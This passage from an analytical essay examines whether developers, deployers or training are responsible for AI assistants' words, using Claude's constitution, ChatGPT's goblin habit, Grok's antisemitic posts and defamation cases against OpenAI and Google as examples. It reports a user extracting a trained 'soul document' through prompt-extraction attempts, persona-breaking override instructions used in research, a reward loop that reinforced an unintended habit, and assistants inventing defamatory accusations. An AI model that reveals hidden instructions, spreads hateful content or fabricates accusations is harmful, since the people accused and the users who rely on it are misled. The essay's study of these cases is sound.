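Whether the bank was careless may depend on where the false sentence came from. If the bank's instructions pushed Mira to sound certain, the bank could have rewritten them. If the model picked up the habit in training, the bank would probably blame the developer. Most proposals for dividing responsibility rely on a distinction like this. It is easy to draw for Mira because she is an invented example whose layers are already labelled, but a customer of a real bank sees one block of text.

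The companies behind real assistants can see far more than that. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each publicly explained how people's writing and a model's training combined in their assistants. Their accounts show how far someone with inside access can separate the two.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the character document for the Claude models, seems at first to be clearly human writing. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes), more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the discussion of what Claude is. More than a dozen people outside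 the company, including a Catholic bishop, commented in detail.

The acknowledgements also credit several Claude models, which commented on drafts and in many cases "provided first-draft text for the authors above". Anthropic doesn't mark the passages that began this way. A sentence in the constitution may therefore have started as a model's learned output, which Askell or Carlsmith then kept, edited or replaced.

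Training mixes the sources further. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and has Claude produce more training material from it. Claude writes texts that help a model understand the constitution, conversations where the constitution might matter, and replies that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible replies. So a new Claude model learns partly from material that an older model wrote, based on a document that models helped to draft.

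Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to it. The company promises to report such departures, for example in its models' system cards. Askell told Lawfare that without a document like this, people can't always tell whether a model's trainers intended its bad behaviour.

But we can't tell from Anthropic's intentions whether the writing or the training produced a given behaviour. Anthropic says that a model's flaws may come from "flawed value specifications or flawed training methods or both". Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person. If Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule, Claude might learn that it is the kind of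 entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The written rule would then have caused a trait that nobody wrote, and that trait could show up in unrelated conversations, such as one about tax.

This is a worry rather than an experimental result, but it is reasonable because narrow training changed a model's whole character in the coding experiments by Betley and colleagues. If the worry is right, we can't trace a behaviour by looking for it in the document, because a rule can have effects that look nothing like the rule.

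### A text recovered from the model

Sometimes a model reproduces human-written text almost word for word. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss tried to get it to reveal its system prompt. Claude models often invent parts of their system prompts, but this one kept including a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss regenerated the reply ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that he then had several copies of the model reconstruct the text together. The reconstructed text was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's character, its ethics and Anthropic's mission.

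The text wasn't in the system prompt. Askell confirmed that it was based on a real document, a predecessor of the constitution, and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She called most of the extracted versions "pretty faithful" to the original.

This complicates the distinction between scripted text and learned generation. The model generated the document a piece at a time, as it generates everything else, and no software inserted a stored copy into the reply. Yet people at Anthropic had chosen most of the words. Whether the text counts as scripted or learned therefore depends on whether one is asking who composed it or how it was produced.

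Weiss's ten attempts were good evidence that the model had learned a particular text, but they couldn't show where the text came from. A model can consistently repeat something it made up, and Willison waited for Askell's confirmation before reporting the story. Askell's description, "pretty faithful", still leaves open where individual phrases came from. In the recovered text, Anthropic's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet". The published constitution also describes a bet, but the word it rejects is "contradiction". Anthropic probably changed the wording between versions, but without the original, an outsider can't rule out that the model supplied "cognitive dissonance" itself.

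Such recoveries also seem to be rare. Hyperdimensional's *Heiliger Dankgesang* reports that, as far as anyone can tell, only Opus 4.5 carries a copy of its character document in this way. Tracing may become harder now that the constitution is public. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi expects the document and the many discussions of it to spread through the training data of later models, including those from other companies. A competitor's assistant could then repeat one of Askell's phrases even if that company had never used the constitution in character training.

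### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI had the opposite problem, a habit that nobody seemed to have written. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

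Mentions of goblins increased with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern. Creature words were especially common in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. The instructions for Nerdy described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, the average Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average non-Nerdy reply.

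OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit, so the responsibility may not lie only with whoever wrote the instructions. The passages of those instructions that the company published don't mention creatures. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, each answer gets a score called a reward, and the higher-scoring kinds become more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

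This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies, but a third of the mentions were in other replies. OpenAI therefore tracked the words over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions. They increased by nearly the same proportion in each case, even though the reward applied only when the instructions were present. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
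2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for a further round of training, in which the model learns to imitate them.
5. The model becomes more likely still to use the word.

The examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins many times. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

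OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI attributes the drop to retiring the personality, not to any change in the model, which is good evidence that the personality's instructions were one cause. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the problem, and by then the habit no longer depended on the instructions.

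OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. The company therefore added a written instruction to suppress mentions of goblins when the model ran in Codex, and published a command that users could run to delete the instruction. A programmer reading a goblin-free reply in Codex could not tell from the reply that a written instruction was suppressing a learned habit. That habit had itself grown out of an attempt to train the model to follow other instructions.

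### Grok's posts of July 2025

While OpenAI had months to study a mostly harmless word, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain within days why its chatbot Grok had publicly praised Hitler.

Grok answers posts on X, which Musk also owns. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", according to Fortune (2025). On the evening of 6 July 2025, xAI added several lines to Grok's published system prompt. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, these included instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

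The new lines were an obvious possible cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council wrote that they had turned Grok into "an antisemitism machine". xAI, however, blamed other lines. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said a software update late on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

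xAI said it had found the responsible lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

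If this is right, several groups of people contributed to the posts. xAI's staff wrote the instructions, users of X wrote the messages whose tone Grok reflected, and the model composed the replies from what it had learned. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and an instruction to match the tone of a thread would probably be harmless in a thread about gardening.

Not everyone accepted xAI's account. The company blamed lines that it said had come back by accident, rather than those it had recently added on purpose. Yet The Decoder reports that xAI also removed the permission for politically incorrect statements from Grok 3 after the posts. This may have been a precaution, but it suggests the company wasn't sure the newer lines were harmless.

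Critics also disagreed with xAI about how much the model itself contributed. The company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But in its first statement, xAI had promised to update the model "where training could be improved". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the posts probably came from an early release of the next model, Grok 4. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she said a fix would probably require retraining and changes to the prompt would only be "Band-Aids". PolitiFact blamed both the training material and the instructions. Reichlin-Melnick pointed out that Grok had already used "every damn time", a stock phrase of online antisemites,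 hundreds of times. The 16-hour update can't have caused any uses before 7 July.

Musk suggested that users were another possible source of the posts when he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users did provoke some of the posts, but Engadget reports that Grok made others without such prompting.

xAI's ablations could show that the three lines made a difference, but not that the lines were sufficient by themselves. Suppose two models receive the same instruction to match a thread's tone, and one repeats the slurs while the other declines. The instruction is a cause of the first model's reply, and so is whatever in its training made it obey. We can't sensibly ask what percentage of the reply each of them caused, any more than we can ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

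Testing a model on many questions can still show how much its instructions affect its answers. The Decoder reports that The New York Times tested Grok this way as xAI changed its system prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Times took this as a sign that Musk had only limited control over Grok through system prompts.

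Grok 4, released on 9 July, soon showed that words can also get into an assistant's replies through web search. On contentious questions it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, but knew who had made it and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme about MechaHitler, so one model's posts had become source material for its successor within about a week. xAI responded with another written instruction, that answers must "stem from your independent analysis".

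### Prompted and trained characters compared

Companies usually have to work backwards from a system already in use, but researchers can give a character to one model through instructions and to another through training, and compare the two. The difference is sometimes easy to see. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to "act paranoid" kept interrupting its answers with refusals and reminders that, as an AI, it wasn't really experiencing paranoia. Versions trained to respond in a paranoid way left out the reminders. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, one said that its boss had been giving it the silent treatment.

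Maiya and colleagues found that their trained characters resisted attempts to break them better than prompted ones did. They added one of eight instructions to drop the act, such as to "ignore any notions of role-play", to each of 500 prompts. Another program then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant.

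In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and a trained model had to continue when the user wrote, "Tell me more." The guessing program's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for a Llama model trained only on the teacher's answers and 0.95 after the model had also trained on its own reflections and conversations with itself. So the stage of training furthest from the human-written statements made the character more stable.

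These results suggest a simple check, telling an assistant to stop pretending and seeing what disappears. It would be hard to use on Mira. The guessing program had only 11 personas to choose from, and several, such as the sarcastic and poetic ones, are easy to recognize. Mira's friendliness is much closer to an assistant's ordinary manner, so it might remain even if the bank's instructions had caused most of it. The bank could also have instructed Mira never to step out of character.

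In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, to estimate how strongly the network represented each claim as true. On this scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

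A large Llama model given only a system prompt answered every question about its identity in character, but the probe found little change in what the model registered as true. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, while the character training that Maiya and colleagues developed raised it by 0.124. The researchers also had the models assert an outdated belief and then asked whether they were sure. The model trained on 300 answers stood by the belief 14.2% of the time, and the character-trained model 62.3%.

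Two models can therefore make the same claim about the aether while their internal activity differs. But this difference doesn't neatly separate instructions from training, since the model trained on 300 answers looked more like the one that had only a prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues also kept the persona's system prompt when they tested the trained models, so their figures reflect training and instructions together. They acknowledge that the probe may be measuring something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

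Even when a character is specified only in a prompt, most of its behaviour is learned. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the system prompt that specifies a persona from the resulting pattern of behaviour, which may be almost absent until the model is prompted for it. For example, the prompt "You are Voldemort" doesn't mention threats or contempt for Muggles, which the model learned from its training data.

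Trained characters can have sources outside their character documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories in which a character who resembled an AI assistant and a less similar one behaved in opposite ways. In the situation that triggered the behaviour, the trained assistant tended to act like the character it resembled. It did so even in reply to a user's first message, though less often than in a longer conversation. If commercial training works in the same way, novelists who wrote about robots may have influenced how an assistant behaves.

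The same kind of document can also have different effects in different models, which someone who had only read the document couldn't have predicted. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends statements about who the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", over rules for particular situations. Google's Gemma model needed more than about two million tokens of such training before it improved, and the results on Qwen were weaker.

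### From many replies to one sentence

A character document's influence is easiest to trace when the document includes an unusual instruction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes constitutions with instructions to be honest, avoid harm and prefer six cheeses more common in America to six European ones. The researchers used the cheese preference to track how strongly the model followed its constitution. Honesty was less useful for this because the model was already partly honest before character training, which made the rule's effect harder to see.

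Mira's "I'll always be straight with you" is similarly hard to attribute. The bank asked for honesty, the developer very likely did too, and people in the training text often say such things. The bank could much more easily have worked out who was responsible for an unusual remark, such as praise for American cheese.

The bank could still run an experiment, asking Mira the customer's question a thousand times with the line about being straight with customers and a thousand times without it. If the promise appeared 600 times with the line and three times without it, the bank could be almost certain that its instruction had produced the promise this customer read. If a false cancellation period appeared 200 times with the line and 180 times without it, the instruction would have made the error slightly more common, perhaps by making Mira sound more confident. But no test could show whether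 this customer had received one of the 20 or so extra errors or one of the 180 that would have occurred anyway.

OpenAI's figures have the same limit. An increase of 175% means that for every 100 mentions of goblins before the launch of GPT-5.1, there were 275 after it. Something about the new model accounts for 175 of those, but they look just like the other 100, some of which presumably appeared in chats with users who were writing fantasy novels.

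A single sentence can sometimes be traced. Software can keep a record of every fixed line it inserts, so the bank can prove where "Mira can make mistakes" came from. A long passage that matches a known document almost word for word, as Weiss's text did, very probably comes from that document. But "you can cancel the loan within 30 days without a fee" is so short and ordinary that thousands of web pages may contain something similar, and finding one wouldn't show that the model had drawn on it.

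Asking the assistant doesn't help much either. After the July posts, Grok told users that xAI had "fixed a bug that let deprecated code turn me into an unwitting echo". This agreed with xAI's statement, but it was another generated reply, and Grok could have been repeating that statement.

Neither of the companies behind Mira could use all of these methods alone. The bank can change its instructions and compare the results, but it can't inspect the rewards or training data that shaped the developer's model. The developer can inspect those, but it may never have seen the bank's instructions. Customers can't do either, which is another reason not to make them prove how a sentence was made.

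Tests across many replies are more useful for judging the companies' decisions. They can show that an instruction made false answers more common, or that a reward encouraged a bad habit, and that somebody could have changed the instruction or reward.

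## Must someone have known or intended the words?

Someone who can change an assistant's instructions may not know that a particular reply is false. Nobody at the bank had seen the sentence about the 30 days when Mira's customer read it, so nobody there could have known it was wrong. This hardly matters in a claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada, where carelessness is enough. It matters much more in defamation, which a builder could claim if Mira falsely accused them of fraud, because the result can depend on what somebody knew when the words were sent.

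Judges developed the rules on knowledge for people who write, edit, print or sell texts. In 2025 and 2026, courts in Georgia, Munich and Delaware had to apply those rules to sentences that no employee had read before a user did.

### Publishers and distributors

A newspaper that prints a reader's letter accusing a dentist of fraud is liable for the accusation much as if one of its reporters had made it, because an editor chose the letter and could have checked it. The owner of a kiosk that sells the newspaper can't read every page of every paper, and so is normally liable only for selling it after learning of the accusation or having good reason to know of it. Lawyers call the newspaper a publisher and the kiosk a distributor. A complaint that tells a distributor what is wrong is called notice, and a distributor who has received it can no longer plead ignorance.

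Online services fitted neither description well. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, which carried newsletters it didn't review, as a distributor. Four years later a New York state court treated Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous user's attack on an investment firm, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under these rulings, a company that moderated its boards risked more liability than one that ignored them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

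Section 230 can protect a company even after it has been told that a post is false. In 1997 a federal appeals court heard the case of Kenneth Zeran, whose phone number an anonymous user had put in AOL adverts for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran had told AOL that the adverts were fake, which would have put a kiosk owner on notice, but the court held that Section 230 still protected AOL. So if the section covers generated text, a person defamed by an assistant could complain to the company repeatedly without making it liable.

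### Whose content is a generated sentence?

Section 230 covers only other people's content. Anyone responsible for creating or developing information, even in part, counts as its provider, so a company can host a text and also be one of its providers. A federal appeals court applied this in 2008 to Roommates.com, which made people looking for shared housing answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Because the site required the answers and supplied the options users chose from, it couldn't use Section 230 to defeat claims that this part of the site was discriminatory.

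An AI company seems to contribute far more than that. If a model writes that someone embezzled money, and no website ever made the accusation, the accusation has no other provider. In 2023, during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that software does more than select and digest existing content when it writes poetry or polemics.

The case for protection starts with the source of the words. A model learned its phrases from other people's writing, a search assistant also uses pages it retrieves, and the user's prompt sets the subject. Google's ordinary search results have long combined other people's text automatically. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself and found his name just after the words "indecency with a child". A page of case reports listed his lawsuit next to an unrelated criminal case, and Google's preview had run the two together.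 In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. A defender of AI summaries could argue that a summary that confuses two people makes the same mistake using more advanced software.

There is also a practical argument. A company that could be sued over any of its assistant's billions of replies may stop the assistant from discussing real people at all, including people whose misconduct the public ought to know about.

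But the comparison with O'Kroley's preview is limited. The words he objected to were on the page, and the preview showed where Google had cut them. A model that confuses two people writes a new sentence attributing one person's actions to the other. Protection is easiest to defend when an assistant quotes a web page and hardest when the accusation has no source. A fair paraphrase of somebody else's false accusation falls in between. In that case, a court might have to trace the sentence to its origin, which even the companies often can't do.

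The Georgia and Delaware decisions leave the question open. The Georgia judge dismissed the claim on other grounds. In Delaware, Google challenged other parts of the claim and assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The Munich court ruled on the nearest European equivalent of the question.

### Google's overview of a Munich publisher

In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The AI overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as tricking customers into subscriptions, demanding money they had already paid and changing names to make the firm harder to identify. It also included advice to refuse unjustified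 demands and find a lawyer. Six days later, a second overview added unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that customers couldn't remember.

According to the judgment by Landgericht München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, some of this came from a law firm's article warning about a different business. Google listed the article as its first source, but neither it nor any other linked page connected that business with the publisher.

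The publisher and a subsidiary asked the court for an injunction. Google replied that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so had to act only after someone showed it an obvious violation. German law distinguishes between a party that causes an interference directly and one that contributes to it indirectly, for example by hosting what others write. This distinction serves some of the same purposes as the one between publishers and distributors. A court can order either party to stop even if that party is not at fault, but an indirect contributor usually has to act only after notice.

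On 28 May 2026, the court held that Google was directly responsible. The overview presented the search results in its own words and under its own headings, starting with an answer to the user's question and ending with advice. More importantly, it contained accusations that none of the linked pages made, which the court called "independent, new" statements. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

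Google relied on two rulings by Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court ruled that search engines don't have to check pages before listing them, because people couldn't use the internet without search and the search company has no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges answered that people can manage without AI overviews, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The other ruling, from 2013, required Google to act on autocomplete suggestions only after it learned of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished that case because an overview answers a question, whereas autocomplete only suggests one.

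Google also argued that the links showed readers that the information came from other people, and that people know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that readers could check the links, but held that people who make false statements aren't normally excused just because further research would disprove them. German courts already take this approach to newspaper front pages, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview made sense without the linked pages, and the court found no hint in it that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

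The judges were also worried about leaving the publisher without a remedy. The publisher couldn't sue the law firm, because the firm had written nothing about it. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to remove a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove. The court closed this responsibility gap by making Google answer for the statement.

The gap is a good reason to give the publisher a remedy, but a weaker one for calling Google the speaker. The court could have treated Google as a distributor and required it to investigate every serious complaint. The judges said that a duty to check might arise only after notice. They didn't need to decide whether it did, because the publisher's lawyers had complained by email and through Google's online form on 2 February, and a similar overview appeared eight days later. The publisher would probably have won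 whether the court treated Google as a speaker or as a distributor.

Because the statements were Google's own, the court refused it the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content. It also gave little weight to Google's freedom of opinion. Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law often protects even when they are unfounded, but the court wrote that these came from an algorithm and didn't express a conviction that anyone had formed. Goffman's "principal" both holds the view expressed and answers for it, whereas Google had to answer for a view that nobody there held.

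The court banned most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling was an interim injunction, so the publisher only had to make its case credible, which it did partly through a sworn statement. A full trial could turn out differently, and another court might distinguish an overview that invents a connection from one that faithfully repeats its sources. The Munich judges seem to have been willing to go beyond invented connections. They held that Google had adopted even complaints that customers might have made in online reviews, because the overview reworded them.

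An earlier German decision had reached a similar result for a chatbot. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg granted an interim injunction against xAI after Grok posted on X that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it appeared on the account xAI ran for Grok. That makes attribution easier than in Munich, since readers expect a post to come from the account's owner.

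### A reader who didn't believe ChatGPT

The first important American decision went the other way, although the case involved an unusual reader. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT's answer included the false claim that Mark Walters, who hosts radio programmes about gun rights, was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

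Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt ChatGPT's accusation against Walters. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

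Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the claim in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. She gave three reasons, any one of which would have been enough (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as a statement of fact without checking it. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI before the question of its knowledge arose, because they affected whether the words had a defamatory meaning at all.

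Cason's second reason was that Walters hadn't proved fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of the precautions that "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have taken, and he had none. He argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason rejected this because it would replace the negligence standard with strict liability, under which OpenAI would be liable for every mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent them.

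Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters offered no expert to contradict this. He admitted that he had suffered no loss, and he couldn't recover punitive damages because he hadn't asked OpenAI for a retraction.

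A law clinic at New York University had suggested a middle way between strict liability and no liability. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, it advised the court not to find fault just because OpenAI knew of the general risk of invented answers. Instead, a plaintiff should have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the false statement. Walters might have proposed, for example, that ChatGPT refuse to summarise a document it can't open. This test suits generated text, where nobody chose the sentence, because it depends on a design choice that somebody could have made differently.

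Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but two possible lessons make him uneasy. If a company can avoid liability by printing warnings, lawsuits of this kind will no longer succeed. And if courts judge OpenAI by its industry's standards, OpenAI will nearly always pass, because it largely sets those standards.

The decision need not mean that warnings are always enough. In this case, they were combined with what Riehl already knew about ChatGPT, the foundation and the date of the lawsuit. A landlord who asks an assistant about a prospective tenant may see the same warning and still reject the tenant, without knowing which sentence the warning applies to. Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), gives equal prominence to OpenAI's warnings and to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the answer. Few plaintiffs will face a reader who admits this.

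### Bringing knowledge home to a person

The actual malice rule comes from a dispute over an advertisement that the New York Times printed in 1960. The advertisement, an appeal by supporters of the civil rights movement, contained several errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued. Stories in the Times's own files contradicted parts of the advertisement. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that this didn't prove that the newspaper knew of the errors, because the people responsible for the advertisement there had to have known of them.

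A model's training data resembles those files. The data, or the web pages an assistant retrieves, may contain the truth about a person without anyone at the company knowing that the assistant is about to contradict it. The rule also does little to support the view that the assistant itself is the speaker. If a probe like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used showed that a network had registered an accusation as false while generating it, that might be useful evidence about the model, but a plaintiff would still need to show that a person knew the accusation was false.

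Robby Starbuck is now trying to find such a person at Google. In July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss his claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this early stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether he could possibly win, so the decision doesn't establish what Google did. Adams says explicitly that she isn't endorsing the allegations.

Starbuck alleges that he first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Google merged Bard into a newer product, Gemini. In July and August 2025, Starbuck sent two written notices that reached Google's legal department.

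He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced after that, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted women, taken part in the riot at the US Capitol and shot a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that any of this is true.

Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he has to prove actual malice. Adams applied the rule from Sullivan's case that the state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. It isn't enough that Google as an organisation had received complaints. But plaintiffs can prove malice with circumstantial evidence, such as a refusal to correct a known error, and Adams found it possible that the notices would provide such evidence. The notices might have listed the same false statements, and the people who policed the AI's output might have read those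 notices, been able to act and done nothing.

Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers and not its engineers. Adams replied that hardly any case law explains how to apply the rule to AI. She reasoned that managing such a system is a team effort, and she couldn't rule out that the legal department included some of the responsible people. Starbuck will eventually have to show who read the notices, what they understood and what they could have done. At trial he will also have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence.

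As further evidence of malice, he alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argued that he had used manipulative prompts to get this answer, but Adams declined to assume so. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own design, had found that Google built it to defame people like him, and had reported this accurately. If so, Google would have acted deliberately.

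This is a defensible reading of a lenient procedural rule, and Adams leaves room to reconsider once there is evidence. But the admission itself is weak evidence. A model can produce a confession, just as it can produce a criminal record, because it fits the conversation. A true confession would require private information about the developer's motives, and this one, like Grok's explanation of its July posts, could repeat what the model had read or what the user had suggested. Emails between engineers would be far better evidence of a plan to harm Starbuck.

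Adams treated another of the AI's alleged statements in the same way. To prove defamation, Starbuck has to show that somebody besides himself received the false statements. He alleges that the AI gave the number of people who had received falsehoods about him as 2,843,917. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on a system whose output, by his own account, was constantly made up. Adams answered that some of the output could still be true. Starbuck probably doesn't need the figure, because he also describes two people who approached him about claims they had read. He will have to identify them later.

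Google relied on Cason's decision, but Adams distinguished it on several grounds. Cason had evidence of what Riehl saw and believed, while Google's warnings weren't in Starbuck's complaint, and Adams couldn't tell who had seen them. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false, whereas Starbuck says he told Google beforehand.

### Stopping the words and paying for them

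The Munich publisher wanted Google to stop, while Starbuck wants money, which explains a good part of the difference between the two cases. An order to stop applies to the future, so whether anyone at Google knew in January that the overview was false has little bearing on whether Google should show it again in June. Complying also places little burden on Google. Damages take money for something that has already happened, and the fear of paying them may discourage people from publishing true statements that they can't easily prove. That is why American law protects speakers who make honest mistakes about public figures.

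German law also generally requires at least negligence before someone has to pay damages for a false statement, so the publisher would have had to prove more if it had asked for compensation. The order it did get would be hard to get in the United States, because American judges are very reluctant to restrain speech before a full trial.

A claim for damages by a private individual or ordinary business in the United States falls between these two kinds. Since 1974 the Supreme Court has let states award private plaintiffs compensation on proof of negligence. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It also alleged that customers had cancelled contracts. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company can try to prove that Google was careless,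 without having to find a Google employee who knew the truth. Its alleged losses also make it a stronger plaintiff than Walters, who had none.

In a public figure's case, a complaint can supply the knowledge that was missing when the model wrote the sentence. This happens more easily with generated text than with print. A newspaper usually learns of an error after publication, which is too late to show that anyone knew of it at the time. An assistant writes a new answer each time someone asks, so if it repeats an accusation after a complaint, somebody at the company may already know that the accusation is false.

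Notice that one statement is false isn't necessarily notice that the others are. The 22 statements in Starbuck's case accuse him of many different things, and an employee who learns that an accusation of assault is false hasn't learned whether an accusation about a shooting is false too. The employee has learned that the system invents crimes for this man, so letting it keep answering questions about him might be reckless. But recklessness here requires serious doubts about the truth, and merely failing to investigate doesn't qualify. Courts haven't yet said whether doubts about everything a system writes on a subject would meet that standard.

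A complaint may also be wrong. A dishonest company could complain about accurate reports of its frauds, and an assistant's developer might find it cheaper to block the subject than to check. The court in Zeran's case gave this as a reason to protect AOL even after notice. The worry is serious, but it supports making companies investigate complaints, as the Munich court wanted, rather than making them liable whenever they fail to delete something. Investigating is easier when the company has the sources its own system used than when the only witness is an anonymous user.

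### If Mira defamed a builder

Suppose the customer who cancelled the builder's job over the invented fraud conviction had asked Mira for a loan to extend a kitchen, and nobody at the bank or the developer had heard of the builder.

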